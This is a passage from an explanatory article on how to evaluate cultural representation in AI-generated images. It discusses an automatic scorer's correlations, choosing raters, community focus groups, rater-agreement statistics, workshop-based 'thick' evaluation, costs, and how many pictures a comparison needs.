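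- Generated pictures: 0.56² ≈ 0.31
- Natural pictures: 0.66² ≈ 0.44

CAIRE accounts for about 31% of the variance in people's ratings of generated pictures and 44% of the variance in their ratings of natural ones. Some of the remaining variance may be noise in the human ratings.

Retrieval contributed little to these correlations. The same VLM without it reached 0.52 and 0.61, or 27% and 37% of the variance. The text-only version that did best on the rare items reached only 0.42 and 0.53, so no single version produced both of the paper's main results. Looking up an article helps much more with obscure objects than with everyday things such as breakfast.

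The correlations may also overstate how well CAIRE judges pictures of a single country. Only a tenth of the pictures were made or collected for each country, so a scorer could do fairly well by recognising which pictures were meant for, say, Egypt, even if it could not tell a good picture of Egypt from a bad one. The correlations were also generally lower for Mexico, Egypt and Nigeria than for India, Germany and Russia. Yayavaram and colleagues suggest that uneven training data and gaps in the knowledge base may explain this, so retrieval reduces the circularity but does not remove it.

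CAIRE also measures relevance rather than correctness. If a generator draws a hanbok with its ribbon tied wrongly, CAIRE will probably still find the article on hanbok and give Korea a 5. It is well suited to detecting a garment from the wrong country, but not mistakes in the right one.

### Whom to recruit as raters

Nayak and colleagues required raters to have been born in the country, hold its nationality and have spent most of their first 18 years there. Raters also had to live in the country, except those from China. The study used 25 to 83 raters per country and paid them $10 to $15 an hour.

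These rules exclude outsiders but don't make the raters representative of the country. In Chile, men provided 78% of the ratings. They gave an average of 0.68 for alignment with the prompt, while women gave 0.80. Weighting men and women equally would raise Chile's average for the same pictures from about 0.71 to 0.74. Age may matter even more, since Chilean raters under 25 averaged 0.77 and those aged 45 or over averaged 0.45. But Chile had only 35 raters, so the older group may have been very small.

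Nationality is also too broad a criterion for choosing judges for many items. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops on images of South Asia in which two Pakistani participants gave very different accounts of how Nauroz, the spring new year, is celebrated. A third had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. To check whether a picture of Nauroz in Skardu is right, a tester needs people from Skardu.

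Recruitment should therefore start from the test items. For each item, the tester should list the groups who practise the tradition and recruit from them, recording each person's region, age, gender and any religious or caste background that affects how they practise it. Local partners can help decide which differences matter. For example, Hindus are a majority in India but a minority in Pakistan, so the same quota for Hindus would mean different things in the two countries.

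### What two community studies found

Rating forms can only measure the faults their designers thought of. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, instead asked people to define the faults themselves. They recruited 15 participants with knowledge of Pakistan, 13 of India and 8 of Bangladesh. Each attended two 90-minute focus groups and suggested prompts between the sessions. The researchers used four generators to make pictures from 120 prompts, and participants discussed what the models had got right and wrong.

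Some pictures did not show the subject at all. A prompt for "Heer Ranjha", a love story from rural Punjab, produced a lone man who looked like a monarch. Others showed a default culture, which was not always Western. Participants from Pakistan and Bangladesh complained that pictures of "a South Asian family" looked Indian, and pictures of Bangladeshi Language Day contained Hindi writing. Within India, the default was upper-caste and North Indian. Participants also complained about clichés, such as poverty and dusty streets in pictures of Peshawar.

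A test that used countries as a proxy for culture would miss caste. A Dalit academic (Dalits are at the bottom of the Indian caste hierarchy) pointed out that a picture of a Dalit family at Diwali showed an upper-caste celebration. A rater from another caste might have given the picture full marks.

The study can't show how often these faults occur. Each participant saw pictures from only four or five prompts, and the researchers chose the pictures. All participants spoke English and 17 were academics, so the group was probably more urban and wealthier than the population. The pictures also came from early generators. The study is best used as a source of faults for a larger test to count.

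In *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures* (2024), Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues ran five focus groups in which people from different Indian subcultures discussed pictures made from English prompts. The researchers describe exoticism and cultural misappropriation as harms that earlier classifications had missed. Participants in the 2023 study also complained about exotic pictures, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one group of participants, although both studies recruited people willing to discuss it in English or from English prompts.

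### What an agreement statistic measures

When several people rate the same pictures, researchers usually report how far they agree. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, is 1 when they always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. By convention, a value of at least 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and a value of at least 0.667 supports tentative ones.

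Alpha depends on the mix of good and bad pictures, as well as on how often raters agree. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of pictures. If half the pictures are bad, the raters would disagree 50% of the time by chance, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. If only a tenth are bad, they would disagree 18% of the time by chance, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.18 = 0.44. A tester should therefore also report the percentage of pictures on which the raters agree.

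In CulturalFrames, alpha was 0.32 for alignment with the prompt and 0.36 for the overall score, far below either threshold. Part of this disagreement was about severity. For example, two Chinese raters complained that a picture didn't show the right porridge for the Laba Festival, but one gave it 0 and the other 0.5. Asking raters to mark faults before judging how serious they are would show how much of the disagreement is about severity.

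High agreement among raters doesn't prove that their ratings are valid for everyone. In the study by Lee and colleagues, five American raters agreed closely with each other (α = 0.86), as did five Chinese raters (α = 0.74). But the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated (correlation −0.12), even though both groups recognised which culture each picture showed. The researchers deliberately included pictures on which the groups were likely to differ, so this doesn't show how often Americans and Chinese disagree in general. But when groups do disagree, averaging their ratings can give a score that matches nobody's opinion, such as a 3 when one group gives a picture 5 and the other gives it 1.

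Majority votes have a similar effect within a country. Suppose 20% of raters belong to a minority, three randomly chosen raters judge each picture, and only members of the minority can see a certain fault. They will form a majority on only about 10% of panels, so the other 90% will miss the fault. It is better to publish each group's ratings separately and investigate any fault that several members of one group report.

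### "Thick" evaluation

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues argue that no rating scale chosen by outsiders can capture what people want from a picture of their culture. They call for evaluation that is "thick" in the anthropologists' sense and includes what a picture means to the people it shows. In their study, 37 people from India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka wrote prompts about their own lives, judged the pictures alone and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. They judged the pictures in five ways:

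| What participants judged | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The Lotus Tower in Sri Lanka has the wrong shape |
| Missingness | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never show a beach |
| Specificity | A sari has a general North Indian style, not a Marathi one |
| Coherence | Tamil clothes and Chinese lanterns appear at the Sinhalese new year |
| Connotation | Every Pakistani man has a beard, which repeats a Western stereotype |

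An automatic judge with a photograph of the Lotus Tower could check the first of these. Judging connotation requires knowing how others have portrayed Pakistanis, because a single picture of a bearded man is not wrong in itself. *JuICE* uses much the same categories for text, and most of the errors its automatic judges missed were in the lower rows of the table.

The discussions also changed what participants asked for. One Pakistani participant wanted to keep traditional clothes in pictures of women because most women wear them in some settings. Another objected that every picture looked the same, and suggested that one in four could show a woman in modern dress. Separate ratings of one picture would have shown only that the two disagreed. With this suggestion, testers can instead measure whether a set of pictures has a mix of clothing, and such a mix may satisfy both people.

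### Cost, comparability and who speaks for a culture

Thick evaluation is expensive. The 36 participants in the 2023 focus groups each received the local equivalent of $300, for a total of $10,800, to discuss a small number of pictures. If each rating in CulturalFrames took two minutes, the 10,911 ratings would have cost about $3,600 to $5,500 in wages. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues accept that their approach is hard to scale.

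One reply is to hold the discussion once and reuse the result. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), focus groups discussed pictures of particular Indian artifacts and sorted them by whether they could be shown, needed improvement or could not be shown. The aim was to turn "appropriate" into specific visible features. Such a rubric also helps with circularity, because a VLM may be unable to judge whether a gele, a Yoruba head tie, is right but may be able to check whether stiff cloth stands up from the head in folds.

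This works only for what people can put into words. Participants in the South Asian workshops sometimes said that a picture had the wrong "vibe" and couldn't explain further. A fixed checklist can also be gamed. Participants in the study by Kiden and colleagues warned that relying too heavily on metrics would make it possible to rig an assessment of cultural sensitivity. Repeating a small workshop whenever the generator changes would show whether pictures that pass the checklist still feel wrong.

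Scores are harder to compare across cultures. If Sri Lankans and Pakistanis each write their own rubric, 80% on one may not mean the same as 80% on the other, because one group may have set a higher standard. Giving everyone the same rubric would not fully solve this, since raters from different countries can also differ in strictness. Comparisons over time or between generators are safer, because the same people can apply the same rubric to both. If a test must compare cultures, the factual items are the best basis, and judgements of connotation should be kept separate.

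The remaining objection is that nobody can speak for a whole culture. A Pakistani participant remarked that officials and ambassadors would want to show the country's best side, while people like him wanted stray cats and electricity poles. A workshop of 11 people can't settle which picture is right, and calling its members "the community" would hide the disagreement. But the same objection applies to any method that relies on human judgement, including a crowd of anonymous raters, and automatic scoring leaves the choice to whoever supplied the training data. Researchers can best respond by stating who took part and how they were chosen, and by publishing the views that lost the vote. The result then describes what those participants recognise as right, not what the whole nation does.

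### How many pictures a comparison needs

Even perfect raters can't make up for too few pictures. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent pictures, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If the measured accuracy is 80% on 50 pictures, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16/50) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. With 400 pictures, the margin falls to about 4 points.

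Comparing two cultures adds the uncertainty of both:

| Pictures per culture | Margin for one culture | Margin for the difference between two | Typical gap between best and worst of ten equal cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 points | 16 points | 17 points |
| 400 | 4 points | 6 points | 6 points |

The last column shows why small tests can't rank cultures. If a generator were exactly 80% accurate for all ten cultures, a test with 50 pictures of each would still typically score the best culture about 17 points above the worst. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 80% and 75% accuracy, a tester would need about 1,100 pictures per culture. Seo had 30 prompts per country and declined to rank the countries for this reason.

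These figures assume independent pictures, but pictures from the same prompt tend to share their faults. Nayak and colleagues found that four pictures from one prompt contained, on average, the equivalent of only 1.5 distinct ones. The effective number of pictures is approximately

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of pictures per prompt and ρ is the correlation between their scores. With 400 pictures from 20 prompts and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 400 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 60, and the margin rises from 4 points to about 10. Repeated draws are necessary for finding out what a generator does by default, but for measuring accuracy, 400 prompts with one picture each are much better than 20 prompts with 20 each.
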